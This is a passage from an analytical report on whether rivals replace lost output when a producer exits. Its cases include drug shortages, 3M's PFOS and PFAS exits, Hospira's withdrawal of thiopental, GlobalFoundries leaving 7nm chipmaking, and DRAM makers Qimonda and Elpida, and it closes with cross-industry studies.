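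Production abroad does not explain the difference either. India made 63 percent of oral solid drugs for the US market in 2025 but only 23 percent of those in shortage. It made 16 percent of all injectables and 26 percent of the volume in shortage, which fits Galdin's finding better. But the United States also made a larger share of the injectables in shortage (57 percent) than of all injectables (47 percent).

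Tablets can still run short when their makers cannot increase production. Drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder became scarce in October 2022 after demand outgrew a large manufacturer's output. The FDA asked other companies to make more, but they could not raise the total supply. Federal production quotas for controlled drugs may have been one reason.

### A shortage is not the same as a fall in output

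Under US law, a drug is in shortage when demand or projected demand exceeds supply, so output can fall without a shortage or rise during one. Suppose the leading producer in a market of 100 units stops making 40, and doctors move those patients to another drug. Output falls by 40 percent, but there is no shortage. If instead demand rises to 130 units and producers make 110, there is a shortage even though output has risen by 10 percent. The companies that still made carboplatin in 2023 may have produced more than before while the drug was in shortage.

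Sources also disagree about how often rising demand causes shortages. GAO found that it contributed to 65 percent of the shortages on the FDA's list in July 2024. Galdin, using older data from the University of Utah, attributes only 4 percent of shortages to a sudden increase in demand. Part of the difference may arise because GAO counts every reason that any manufacturer gives. When one company stops production, its customers turn to the others, who may then report higher demand even though patients need no more of the drug.

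The lists also differ. Utah's includes any supply problem that changes how pharmacists prepare or dispense a drug, or that forces doctors to use an alternative. Pharmacists counted 309 shortages in mid-2023, about three times as many as the FDA listed a year later.

Neither of the two statistical studies directly measures the number of missing units. Yurukoglu and colleagues count days of shortage. Galdin's data show which companies failed to supply a drug and when, but not how much they failed to deliver, so Galdin estimates the quantity with a model. R is hard to calculate from shortage records because a drug whose makers meet 95 percent of demand for five years can have as many shortage days as one that nobody makes.

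## What happened when producers withdrew over safety or conscience?

The vaccine and drug makers above mostly left because production had become unprofitable or had broken down. Concern about possible harm can also lead a producer to drop a product that still has plenty of buyers. Rivals then have customers waiting, but they and regulators also know why the leader left. 3M stopped making a group of fluorochemicals after finding them in people's blood, and the drug company Hospira stopped making an anaesthetic that US prisons used in executions. Both companies explained their decisions publicly, though neither acted purely on principle.

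### 3M and PFOS

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals valued because they resist heat, water and oil. Many hardly break down in nature. Two of the best known are PFOS and PFOA, which each have a chain of eight carbon atoms. Manufacturers make PFOS products from a raw material called POSF, so researchers usually measure output in tonnes of POSF.

On 16 May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making both chemicals. It gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the details in its *Phase-out Plan for POSF-Based Products* (2000). 3M said that the chemicals persisted in the environment and had been found at very low levels in wildlife and in the blood of the general population, so it preferred to focus on other businesses. It denied that these levels endangered anyone's health.

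3M's customers had to place their last orders by October 2000, for no more than half of what they had bought in 1999. 3M planned to cut production to 12.3 percent of the 2000 level in 2001 and 4.5 percent in 2002, and then stop. In those two years it would supply only uses that protected health or safety, had no adequate substitute yet, or were important to government.

3M's share of world output is uncertain. Paul, Jones and Sweetman (2009) estimate in *A first global production, emission, and environmental inventory for perfluorooctane sulfonate* that all producers made 96,000 tonnes of POSF between 1970 and 2002, or about 2,900 tonnes a year. Lim, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Emission Inventory for PFOS in China*, put 3M's historical production at about 37,800 tonnes, which would be 39 percent of that total if both figures cover the same years. But 3M expected to make about 3,670 tonnes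 in 2000. If the other producers made their long-run average of about 1,760 tonnes that year, 3M's share was roughly two thirds.

China then became the main source of new supply:

| Year | 3M's POSF output (tonnes) | China's POSF output (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3,670 | no figure |
| 2001 | about 450 | 30 |
| 2002 | about 165 | no figure |
| 2003 | 0 | under 100 |
| 2004 | 0 | 91 |
| 2005 | 0 | 165 |
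| 2006 | 0 | 247 |
| 2007 | 0 | 195 |
| 2008 | 0 | 250 |

The 3M figures for 2000 to 2002 are forecasts, and those for 2001 and 2002 assume that the raw material declined at the same rate as the finished products. The Chinese figures come from sources that don't fully agree, and Lim and colleagues note that those for 2004 to 2006 may refer to PFOS instead of POSF.

Chinese producers replaced little of 3M's lost output. Their production grew about eightfold between 2001 and 2008, but that increase of 220 tonnes was only 6 percent of what 3M had made in 2000. From 2003 to 2008 China produced at most about 1,050 tonnes in total, while 3M would have made 22,000 at its old rate. Some of the Chinese growth would have happened even if 3M had stayed, since Chinese industry used about half of the output itself.

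The replacement rate, R, was probably very low. By 2011, China was the only country still reporting any production, according to Lim and colleagues. For R to have reached one half in 2008, producers outside China would have had to add about 1,600 unrecorded tonnes a year, more than six times China's whole output.

### Why nobody replaced most of the PFOS

Most of 3M's customers could manage without it. Lim and colleagues reproduce a 3M breakdown for 2000 that they label as global use, although its total of 4,481 tonnes matches 3M's own production plan:

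| Use | Tonnes in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Carpets, clothing, leather and upholstery | 2,160 |
| Paper and food packaging | 1,490 |
| Firefighting foams | 151 |
| Metal plating, electronics, cleaners and other uses | 680 |

Four fifths went into stain-resistant fabrics and greaseproof paper. Their manufacturers could switch to another coating or accept a slightly worse product. 3M asked the EPA to review substitutes and began discussing them with the agency so that customers could change over quickly.

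3M considered its fluorochemicals irreplaceable in many industrial uses because nothing else lowers a liquid's surface tension as far. The demand that remained after 3M's exit came largely from these uses. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2013) report in *Industrial source identification and emission estimation of perfluorooctane sulfonate in China* that Chinese production rose after 2003 to serve metal platers and makers of firefighting foam, photographic materials and semiconductors, at home and abroad. A UK government risk strategy likewise confirmed continuing use in five industrial and professional sectors, but warned that some users might not know what their products contained. It also noted that Swedish inspectors had still found related substances in textile protection products and household cleaners.

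Other PFAS also replaced some of the lost output. *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in the Environment*, a review of the field, links rising levels of a four-carbon compound in air and water to the industry's move to shorter-chain products. R was therefore low for PFOS but higher for PFAS as a whole, so someone worried about persistent chemicals in general would consider the exit less successful.

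Regulation probably explains little of the fall in the first few years. The European Union did not restrict most uses of PFOS until 2008, and countries did not add it to the Stockholm Convention, a UN treaty on persistent pollutants, until 2009. By then 3M had left the business more than six years earlier.

Still, 3M might have cut its output under growing pressure even if it had stayed. If its production had halved steadily between 2002 and 2008, it would have made about 15,600 tonnes over those six years instead of 22,000, so the exit removed less. China's entire output would still have been less than 7 percent of the missing amount. Falling demand is harder to separate from the exit, because many customers switched when 3M told them that supplies would end. The exit caused that part of the fall, and only the loss of customers who would have left anyway counts as an independent cause.

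### PFOA and DuPont

DuPont had bought PFOA from 3M since 1951 to make Teflon. 3M included PFOA in its announced withdrawal, but when 3M stopped making it, DuPont built its own production line in Fayetteville, North Carolina, and started it in late 2002.

PFOS-type products made up over 95 percent of 3M's eight-carbon chemicals, so the rest, including PFOA, came to less than about 240 tonnes a year. A single new plant could make that much, whereas replacing 3M's POSF would have taken thousands of tonnes of capacity.

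DuPont also needed PFOA more than a carpet maker needed PFOS. It used PFOA as a processing aid, an ingredient that helps the polymer form. Without it, DuPont would have had to redesign production of a far more valuable material. Other companies already made PFOA by a different process from 3M's, so the technology was not an obstacle, and 3M's two and a half years of notice gave DuPont enough time to build a plant. DuPont avoided any long interruption, although R can't be calculated exactly from public data on yearly PFOA output.

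Wang, Cousins and colleagues (2014), in *Global emission inventories for C4–C14 perfluoroalkyl carboxylic acid (PFCA) homologues*, estimated that worldwide releases of PFOA and its chemical relatives fell after 2002 but rose again by 2012, while manufacturing of Teflon-like polymers shifted from North America, Europe and Japan towards China. Emissions are an imperfect guide to output because a cleaner plant releases less per tonne, but the renewed rise suggests that 3M's exit did not bring a lasting fall in PFOA use.

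Regulators had more effect. In 2006 eight large companies agreed with the EPA to cut PFOA emissions and the PFOA content of their products by 95 percent by 2010, and to work towards eliminating both by 2015. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Spatiotemporal inventory of PFOS and PFOA in China's air, water and soil* that Chinese PFOA emissions fell from 75 tonnes in 2016 to 0.31 tonnes in 2021. Polymer factories, which had caused 90 percent of the emissions in 2016, adopted other processing aids and recovered more of their PFOA. PFOS emissions fell by 89 percent over the same period. Chinese authorities were restricting both chemicals during these years, and Ouyang and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of the rules and new technology.

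### Did 3M's reason persuade anyone?

3M's exit allowed the EPA to make it harder for other companies to take its place. Under US law, the agency can require companies to notify it before they begin a "significant new use" of a chemical, but it cannot treat a use as new while anyone is still engaged in it. 3M was the sole American producer of PFOS, and once it had given up most uses, the EPA applied the rule to them in 2002. Anyone who wanted to make or import the chemicals for those uses then had to give 90 days' notice, which 3M had never had to do, and the EPA could object during that period.

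It is less clear that 3M's example changed regulators' minds. The company had been discussing the chemicals with the EPA for two years, and the blood tests would have worried officials whether or not 3M left. 3M was also trying to influence the new rules. It asked the EPA to let it supply further uses in 2001 and 2002 if customers needed them, perhaps under an annual cap on production.

Rivals showed little sign of following 3M on principle. DuPont started making PFOA, and by 2006 fifteen Chinese companies were making POSF. The eight companies that later gave up PFOA did so under an EPA programme, six years after 3M's announcement. 3M insisted that the chemicals were harmless at the levels found, which may have given other producers a reason to carry on.

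### 3M leaves PFAS altogether

3M announced in December 2022 that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025, citing tighter regulation and changing stakeholder expectations (3M, 2022). The exit covered fluoropolymers, fluorinated fluids and additives. The chief executive, Mike Roman, again maintained that the chemicals "can be safely made and used".

3M completed the exit on schedule, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026), but it still expects to use PFAS from other suppliers in some of its products. ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, says there are thousands of these products in *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026). 3M has thus become a customer of the remaining producers, which supports demand for their output.

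*Global inventory of fluoropolymer production plants and their associated PFAS environmental contamination* (Miller, Kleemann and colleagues, 2026) identified 52 working fluoropolymer plants in 11 countries, so the remaining industry is large. R for 3M's exit is still unknown, because less than a year has passed and a count of plants does not show how much each one makes. R will probably vary by product, since fluoropolymers have many other producers, while some of 3M's specialised fluids may have had few.

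### Hospira and sodium thiopental

Hospira was the only American maker of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that doctors had largely stopped using by 2011. According to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011), 34 of the 35 US states with lethal injection used the drug, usually to make the prisoner unconscious before two other drugs stopped the breathing and the heart.

Hospira had already stopped making Pentothal when it decided to discontinue the drug. It halted its line in North Carolina in early 2010 because of a problem with a raw material, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Maker of anesthetic used in executions is discontinuing drug*, and the shortage forced some states to postpone executions that year. The company planned to restart production at a more modern plant in Liscate, near Milan. But Italy has no death penalty, and its authorities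 wanted Hospira to control the drug "all the way to the ultimate end user", according to a company statement quoted in DrBicuspid's *Politics prompt permanent end to U.S. Pentothal production* (2011). Hospira sold mainly to wholesalers and could not promise that none of the drug would reach a prison, so it gave up the product on 21 January 2011.

Hospira had long objected to the use of its drug in executions but kept selling it, so Italy's demand and the risk of legal liability there explain its exit better than its own objections do. The company told Live Science that the talks with Italy had played no part in the earlier shortage. Like Ben Venue's closure, the exit made an existing stoppage permanent. Hospira had hoped to resume supply in early 2011.

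### How states found other drugs

Prisons had begun looking for other drugs and suppliers before Hospira announced its exit. Oklahoma used pentobarbital, another barbiturate, which vets use to put animals down, in a December 2010 execution. In the week of Hospira's announcement, Ohio said it would use a large dose of pentobarbital alone, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2011). Arizona and California had turned to foreign suppliers of thiopental, and Nebraska had bought some from India that would expire in 2012. Florida, which still relied on the usual three drugs, needed a new procedure and expected prisoners to challenge it in court.

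Executions continued at almost the same rate:

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executions | 52 | 46 | 43 | 43 | 39 | 35 | 28 | 20 |

R was zero for American thiopental, since no other domestic company started making it. But states wanted a drug that would work in an execution, and pentobarbital met almost all of that need within a year. The switch was easier because executions require so little of the drug. At 5 grams per prisoner, 50 executions a year require 250 grams, so a state could rely on an existing hospital product or one small shipment without anyone having to build a factory.

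The larger fall in executions came later, and the exit cannot be its only cause. Executions had peaked at 98 in 1999 and fallen by almost half by 2009, before the shortage. Courts had also been passing far fewer death sentences since the 1990s, and several states abolished the penalty. In 2014 an Oklahoma prisoner took 43 minutes to die after the state switched to another sedative, and problems the following year halted its executions until 2021. The lack of reliable drugs contributed to such failures, as did poor training and planning.

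### Did the drug companies follow Hospira?

Other suppliers did restrict sales to prisons. Shortly after Hospira's announcement, Germany's health minister, Philipp Rösler, asked German companies not to supply thiopental for executions, either directly or through distributors. Chemistry World reported that the German Medical Association backed him. In July 2011 Lundbeck, the Danish maker of the pentobarbital that prisons were using, had its distributors stop selling the drug to prisons. In December the European Union began requiring exporters of both drugs to obtain permission, which governments refuse if the drug might be used in an execution.

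European opposition to the death penalty, together with campaigners who traced the drugs to their makers, probably explains both Hospira's exit and much of what followed, even though the sequence looks as if Hospira set an example. Britain had restricted exports of thiopental to the United States in November 2010, two months before Hospira left, and Italy's objections led to the exit. Hospira's exit drew attention to the issue, but there is no good way to tell how much would have been different without it.

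Lundbeck also showed that a company could refuse to supply prisons and still serve patients, since it kept making pentobarbital for people with epilepsy and changed only how it sold the drug. Hospira's exit had removed thiopental from hospitals as well as prisons, and doctors and anaesthetists voiced concern about losing it. Pfizer bought Hospira in 2015, and in 2016 it barred the use of its drugs in executions, using controls like Lundbeck's.

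The later refusals were harder for states to get around because they covered the substitute too. From 2012 some states turned to compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order, and several passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret, which helped protect the suppliers from pressure by protesters and drug companies. Ohio has not executed anyone since July 2018, and its governor has blamed the difficulty of obtaining drugs. Texas continued with compounded pentobarbital, and in 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas. National executions fell to 11 in 2021, when the pandemic was also causing delays, but exceeded 40 again in 2025.

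## Was output replaced when chipmakers left the most advanced production?

When GlobalFoundries gave up the most advanced chip production in 2018, its two best-known customers had other suppliers within four months. This happened even though few companies know how to run a leading chip factory, and building one costs $10 billion to $20 billion, according to ICLE, a law and economics think tank.

### From eighteen producers to three

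Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, by a length in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means more transistors on the same area of silicon. The names are partly marketing, and Intel's 10nm is roughly equivalent to the 7nm of its rivals TSMC and Samsung (Wong and Plummer, 2023).

In 2001, 18 companies could make chips at 130nm, then the most advanced node, according to SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin*. By mid-2018 only Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries were still competing to make the most advanced chips, and GlobalFoundries' exit left three, IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* reported. Intel made few chips for other companies, so most designers without their own factory could choose only between Samsung and TSMC for those chips.

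The number of chipmakers in the most advanced production fell because each node (generation of manufacturing technology) costs billions of dollars to develop, and a company has to recover that from the wafers (discs of silicon) it sells. Suppose a node costs $3 billion and stays in demand for four years. A company that makes 60,000 wafers a month has to recover about $1,040 on each, but one that makes 200,000 has to recover only about $310. Customers also expect a better node every few years, so companies have to keep spending. This spending is close to what Sutton called an endogenous sunk cost.

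### GlobalFoundries stops at 12 nanometres

GlobalFoundries began in 2009 with the factories of AMD, which designs processors. In 2015 it took over IBM's loss-making chip business. As part of the deal, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion, and GlobalFoundries agreed to supply IBM's server chips for ten years.

On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries (2018) announced that it was putting its 7nm programme "on hold indefinitely" to concentrate on its 14nm and 12nm technology. *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018) reports that the company also stopped its research on 5nm and 3nm. The company's factories stayed open.

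GlobalFoundries' chief technology officer, Gary Patton, told Shilov and Cutress that the company left the most advanced production for financial rather than technical reasons. It had one advanced factory, which could process 60,000 wafers a month and was already full of 14nm orders. Enlarging it or building another, and developing one or two more nodes, would have cost $10 billion to $15 billion. The company's owner, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, had already spent more than $20 billion on the business and wanted profits. Patton also told Moore, in *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the "Bleeding Edge"*, that research costs were rising while fewer customers needed the newest node.

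GlobalFoundries gave a less flattering account in 2021, during a legal dispute with IBM. In a court filing quoted by Data Center Dynamics, it said that it had been unable to finish 7nm on the agreed schedule and that other suppliers already offered 7nm. If so, GlobalFoundries left partly because its rivals were ahead, which would also have made it unusually easy to replace.

### Where AMD's and IBM's orders went

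GlobalFoundries had not yet made any 7nm chips for customers, so its exit removed no existing output at that node. The possible losses were a delay to its customers' products and the 7nm wafers it would have made later.

AMD had little work to move to TSMC because it had already designed its first 7nm graphics chip and server processor for production there. It now sent TSMC its other main 7nm products too. *AMD's 7nm CPUs & GPUs To Be Fabbed by TSMC* (Smith and Shilov, 2018) reports that AMD had begun one chip for GlobalFoundries but had not finished the design. AMD expected no change to its schedule, which its chief executive, Lisa Su, attributed to the company's work to secure access to advanced production (Shrout, *AMD CEO remains confident after foundry partner shift*). A long-standing contract tied AMD to GlobalFoundries, but in January 2019 the two companies amended it so that AMD could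 buy 7nm wafers anywhere without paying a penalty (AnandTech, *AMD Amends Wafer Supply Agreement with GlobalFoundries*).

IBM had relied on GlobalFoundries alone. In December, IBM (2018) announced that Samsung, its research partner for 15 years, would make its 7nm processors. An IBM executive told The Next Platform that servers using them would arrive in late 2021 or early 2022, as planned (*IBM Bets On Samsung Fabs For Power10 Chips*).

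The exit caused no delay relative to that plan. The Next Platform later argued that IBM could have used its Power10 processor a year or more earlier if GlobalFoundries had delivered the 10nm technology it originally promised. Heise reports that Power10 came late, and with 16 cores per socket instead of the planned 24. But GlobalFoundries had dropped 10nm in 2015, so any such delay began with that decision, not with the 2018 exit. The estimate also depends on 10nm arriving on time, although GlobalFoundries' 14nm chips for IBM were about a year late.

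In its complaint in *International Business Machines Corporation v. GlobalFoundries U.S. Inc* (2021), IBM sought to recover the cost of finding another supplier and modifying its systems. GlobalFoundries replied that Samsung was cheaper. The companies settled, so no court decided who was right. IBM also alleged that in July 2018 GlobalFoundries' chief executive had suggested continuing with 7nm for another $1.5 billion, which IBM refused to pay. IBM believed it had already paid for the work, but it would have been in a much weaker position to refuse if nobody else had been making 7nm chips.

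The number of wafers lost is harder to estimate. By 2020 AMD could not get enough chips. Su said that "7nm is tight" (PC Gamer's *AMD is increasing chip supply for Big Navi and Zen 3*) and that demand had exceeded AMD's plans (CRN's *Lisa Su*). If TSMC was selling all the 7nm wafers it could make, any that GlobalFoundries had made would have added to the total. GlobalFoundries' exit seemed harmless in 2018, but it may therefore have reduced supply in 2020.

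That loss was probably small. Patton said GlobalFoundries had never planned to be one of the largest 7nm producers, and in a full factory some of its 7nm wafers would have replaced 14nm ones. TSMC might also have built less capacity if it had faced another competitor.

### Qimonda's plants closed

Memory chips are a different test because the companies that failed were making them in large quantities. DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, is also more standardised than processors, so buyers can usually switch between makers without redesigning their products.

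Qimonda, a German DRAM maker, filed for insolvency on 23 January 2009. TrendForce (2009) put its capacity at 80,000 to 90,000 wafers a month, including the chips Taiwan's Winbond made for it but not the share of output it took from a plant called Inotera. That was nearly a tenth of the 920,000 wafers a month the industry was then processing. A few months earlier the industry had processed 1.25 million a month. The cut of 330,000 was almost four times Qimonda's capacity, so other makers could probably have replaced its output at once.

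Rival chipmakers had little reason to replace Qimonda's output. DRAM prices had been falling for two years and no longer covered even the cost of running the plants. On the first trading day after the Lunar New Year holiday, the spot price of a common chip rose 25 percent to $1.20 (DRAMeXchange's *Qimonda bankruptcy effect, DDR2 1Gb spot price intraday up 25%* (2009)). TrendForce put makers' cash costs at $1.20 to $1.50, so extra output was barely worthwhile even at the higher price.

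The research firm iSuppli expected little immediate effect because of the glut, but it cut its forecast for growth in DRAM output in 2009 from 35 percent to under 30 percent, according to Evertiq. The cut implies a rough ceiling for the replacement rate, R. If output in 2008 was 100, the forecast for 2009 fell from 135 to less than 130. If Qimonda would have made a tenth of the 135, or 13.5, other producers were expected to replace at most 8.5 of that, or 63 percent. The ceiling would be lower if Qimonda's share were smaller.

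Whether the capacity stayed in use depended on who owned it. Winbond made its own-brand chips on the lines that had served Qimonda, according to TrendForce's *Q109 Revenue of WW DRAM Industry Declined 22.3%, say DRAMeXchange* (2009). Inotera had sold 35 percent of its output to Qimonda (Computerwoche), and its new partner, Micron, was to take more. But Qimonda's own US plant shut, and by late March nobody had made a binding offer to keep the company running, according to an administrator's statement on TechPowerUp.

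Qimonda also sold most of its inventory in the first quarter, which hid some of the lost production. By August there was a shortage of DDR3, a newer type of DRAM, and iSuppli expected it to last all year (*Elpida's DRAM Sales Soar in Q2* (2009)). Qimonda's exit may have contributed, but iSuppli blamed low investment, which was delaying the industry's move to a newer production process.

### Elpida's plants kept running

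Elpida, the only Japanese company specialising in DRAM, filed for bankruptcy on 27 February 2012. *Japanese chipmaker Elpida files for bankruptcy* (Kageyama, 2012) attributes the bankruptcy to plunging prices, competition from Samsung and floods in Thailand that had reduced demand. Elpida's market share was 12.8 percent, according to *Elpida saved through a Micron takeover* (eTeknix).

TrendForce said the effect on the industry would depend on what Elpida did with its plants in Hiroshima and Taiwan (Evertiq). The plants stayed in use. Digitimes reported that Apple placed orders for about half of Hiroshima's output. Micron agreed to buy Elpida in July 2012 and completed the purchase a year later. The plants could process more than 200,000 wafers a month, which raised Micron's capacity by about half (CDRinfo's *Micron Buying Elpida For $750M*). Micron paid about $2.5 billion in instalments,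 a fraction of what new factories would have cost, according to AnandTech's *Micron To Acquire Elpida For $2.5 Billion*.

| | Qimonda, 2009 | Elpida, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | nearly a tenth of wafers | 12.8% of the market |
| Buyer for the company | no binding offer by late March | Micron |
| Own plants | US plant closed | kept running |
| R at first | probably well below 1 | probably close to 1 |

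Prices are weak evidence about Elpida's exit. eTeknix's *Elpida's bankruptcy protection causes DRAM prices to rise* attributed a price increase to the separation of the Taiwanese plant, but that plant eventually went to Micron too. TrendForce had already seen prices stop falling and expected them to rise gradually during 2012.

Newcomers played little part in either case. After Micron bought Elpida, three companies had about 90 percent of the DRAM market, going by early 2012 shares from eWeek and eTeknix, so the failure of one would leave only two large rivals to respond. Before Qimonda failed, an iSuppli analyst had told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted the industry would shrink to two or three companies. He said chipmakers had left after every glut, but others had replaced them once DRAM became profitable again.

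### Micron drops its consumer brand

In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory and storage under its consumer brand, Crucial, so that it could supply more to larger customers in faster-growing markets. It was keeping its factories, so its total output did not need to fall. People who build or upgrade their own computers lost a supplier, while data centres could buy more.

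The effect on total output also depends on whether output is measured in wafers or bits. Some memory for AI servers needs more silicon per bit than ordinary memory. If Micron uses the released wafers to make this memory, it will process as many wafers as before but produce fewer bits.

### Why rivals could take over so quickly

GlobalFoundries' customers lost so little time mainly because TSMC and Samsung had started on 7nm years earlier. AMD already had working 7nm chips from TSMC when GlobalFoundries stopped developing its own 7nm process. A company that began building a 7nm factory that day would have needed years to produce any.

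The know-how was scarce, but several companies had it. GlobalFoundries had licensed its 14nm process from Samsung, and in 2015 the two companies and IBM had demonstrated a 7nm test chip together. Chipmakers also buy their most important machines from the same suppliers, which can deliver to whichever chipmakers are still expanding. GlobalFoundries had bought two extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, from the Dutch company ASML, and Patton thought GlobalFoundries would probably sell them. When the US government had to relearn how to make Fogbank, it had no such rival or supplier to turn to.

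Customers also had time to redesign their products. A processor designed for one company's node needs considerable work before another company can make it. IBM had about three years before its servers were due, and AMD had not finished the one chip it had to move. A customer whose product was already on sale would have run short while its engineers redesigned it.

### If TSMC left

These advantages would be much weaker if the departing company were TSMC. It had 69.9 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*. The other contract chipmakers would have to increase their combined revenue by 232 percent to replace that. Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, because advanced wafers cost more than older ones.

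Intel and Samsung brought 2nm products to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), so the world could still make such chips without TSMC, but not enough of them. TechInsights also reports a shortage of leading-edge capacity, so the remaining companies would have little to spare, whereas the DRAM makers had spare capacity in 2009. TSMC's customers would also all have to redesign their chips at the same time for the same two alternatives.

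The best-known estimate, published in 2021 by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, is that replacing the capacity of Taiwan's contract chipmakers elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. That covers older nodes and other Taiwanese companies as well as TSMC's most advanced production, and demand for advanced chips has grown a great deal since. The estimate assumes that the Taiwanese plants are lost. If another company took them over with their staff and kept them running, as Micron did with Elpida's, most of the output could continue.

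More precise estimates would need better data. The OECD found that one commercial database may list a factory as 40nm while another lists the same factory at 40, 65, 90 and 130nm. It says such discrepancies severely limit any assessment of how far one factory could replace another.

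## Which conditions separate exits that shrank output from exits that moved it?

GlobalFoundries' main customers found other suppliers within months, but most of 3M's PFOS output had apparently still not been replaced six years later. The table compares these two exits with eight others. It excludes temporary closures, such as that of Chiron's flu vaccine plant.

| Exit | Leaver's share | Rivals left | Their spare capacity | Lead time | Asset transfer | Could the price rise? | R after 1 year | R after 5 years |
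|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyeth, Td vaccine, 2001 | about 25% | 1 national, 1 regional | little | 11 months | none known | yes | near 0 | probably near 1 |
| Wyeth, flu vaccine, 2002 | unknown | 2 main | some | several months | none known | unknown | probably high | unknown |
| Sanofi, BCG for bladder cancer, 2017 | unknown | 1 | unknown | 5 to 6 years | none known | unknown | unknown | unknown |
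| Ben Venue, injectables, 2013 | varied by drug | usually 2 or 3 | little | 2 years or more | licences; plants stood idle | slowly | unknown | unknown |
| 3M, PFOS, 2000–2002 | 39% to two thirds | several | unknown | unknown | none known | no known limit | probably very low | probably very low |
| 3M, PFOA, 2000–2002 | unknown | several | unknown | up to 2.5 years | none known | no known limit | probably high | unknown |
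| Hospira, thiopental, 2011 | all US output | none in the US | none | unknown | none known | unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Qimonda, DRAM, 2009 | nearly 10% | several | ample | short | some lines; US plant closed | yes, but from below cost | probably well below 1 | unknown |
| Elpida, DRAM, 2012 | 12.8% | 3 large | unknown | none | plants went to Micron | yes | close to 1 | unknown |
| GlobalFoundries, 7nm chips, 2018 | none yet | 2 for most buyers | enough at first | none, as rivals had already started | none | unknown | close to 1 | unknown |

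Seven of the ten exits have no usable figure for the fifth year, and most of the other replacement rates are rough estimates.

### What the lasting falls have in common

Output stayed down for at least five years after two of these exits, from PFOS and American thiopental. In both cases most buyers could use substitutes, so rivals had little demand left to serve even if they knew how to make the product.

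The fall in BCG output may also be lasting, though for a different reason. Patients still needed the vaccine, but the only remaining maker had to build a new plant.

A sale to a buyer who keeps the plant running can prevent most of the fall in output, as Elpida's did, but output can also recover without one. Apparently no other producer took over the plants of 3M, Hospira or Wyeth, but after Wyeth stopped making Td vaccine, other makers restored the supply.

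High capital costs and concentration do not distinguish exits that shrank output from exits that moved it. Both were extreme in advanced chips, yet GlobalFoundries' exit caused little disruption because TSMC and Samsung had already paid for their plants, and the cost of a plant mainly deters firms that have not yet built one.

Rivals also need a reason to use their capacity. Qimonda's competitors had plenty of idle plants but little to gain from running them. Aventis, by contrast, could charge far more for Td vaccine but had to wait for its next batches.

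### A delay or a permanent reduction?

A long lead time, such as that of Td vaccine, delays output but doesn't by itself reduce it permanently.

A temporary gap in supply can still remove more output over many years than a small permanent one. Suppose a producer of 40 units a year leaves, and others replace none of its output for 17 months, then all of it. Buyers lose 57 units in total. If others instead replace 90 percent at once and never replace the rest, buyers lose 4 units a year, and the loss takes 14 years to reach 57. Patients who need a drug now would prefer the small permanent gap. For a pollutant that accumulates, the small permanent gap eventually prevents more harm.

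Some delays become permanent losses, as they do for seasonal flu vaccine. Customers who redesign their products during a shortage may also not return when it ends. A delay can be hard to tell from a permanent loss at first. If a replacement plant takes eight years, R may look permanently low in year five and reach 1 in year nine.

### Studies that follow many exits

Ten exits are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, so research that follows many exits in the same industry is useful. *Drug Shortages Prior to and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Callaway Kim, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) tracked US purchases of 1,866 drugs from 2017 to 2021. Purchases from all makers combined fell by at least a third within six months after 13 percent of the 367 reports of a discontinuation. Among drugs with no reported supply problem at the time, the same drop occurred in 7 percent of cases.

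Most discontinuations therefore did not cause a large national fall in purchases, but rivals may not have replaced most of the lost output. If a company with 20 percent of the market leaves, its exit alone cannot cut purchases by a third, even if R is 0. Stocks could also have kept some purchases steady for six months.

*Supply Chain Events and Risk of Drug Shortage in Canada* (Santhireswaran, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 1,919 supply problems, most of them interruptions. Purchases fell by a third or more after 11 percent of these problems, compared with 7 percent for comparison drugs. Other things equal, the odds of such a fall were 55 percent lower for drugs with five to nine manufacturers than for drugs with one. This may partly be arithmetic, since losing one of five equal producers removes only 20 percent of the market, which is less than a third. The odds were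 also four times as high for drugs with annual sales below $100,000 as for those with sales above $5 million. Small markets may attract fewer replacements, although their sales probably also fluctuate more.

Two studies cast some doubt on the idea that tablets are easier to replace than injectables. In the US data, a reported problem multiplied the odds of a large fall in purchases by 5.4 for oral drugs and by 1.9 for injectables. The Canadian study also found higher odds for oral drugs. However, the sudden falls in purchases that both studies measure can happen because patients switch to another drug, whereas the FDA's list records unmet demand that may last for years. Still, the small number of tablets on that list doesn't prove that tablet makers replace lost output quickly.

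Airlines offer a better measure of total output, because US data cover every carrier's flights. Borenstein and Rose (2003), in *Do Airline Bankruptcies Reduce Air Service?*, studied 17 bankruptcy filings and total domestic flights at 195 airports between 1984 and 2001. Airlines tend to go bankrupt when demand is weak, so the study controlled for national trends, each airport's seasonal pattern, and income and employment in its state. For a large airline with 20 percent of an airport's flights, the estimates imply:

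| Airport size | Total flights in the quarter of the filing | Total flights over five quarters | R if the airline had stopped flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | −1.3% | −2.6% | 0.87 |
| Medium | −5.0% | −9.3% | about 0.5 |
| Small | −5.3% | −0.5% | 0.97 |

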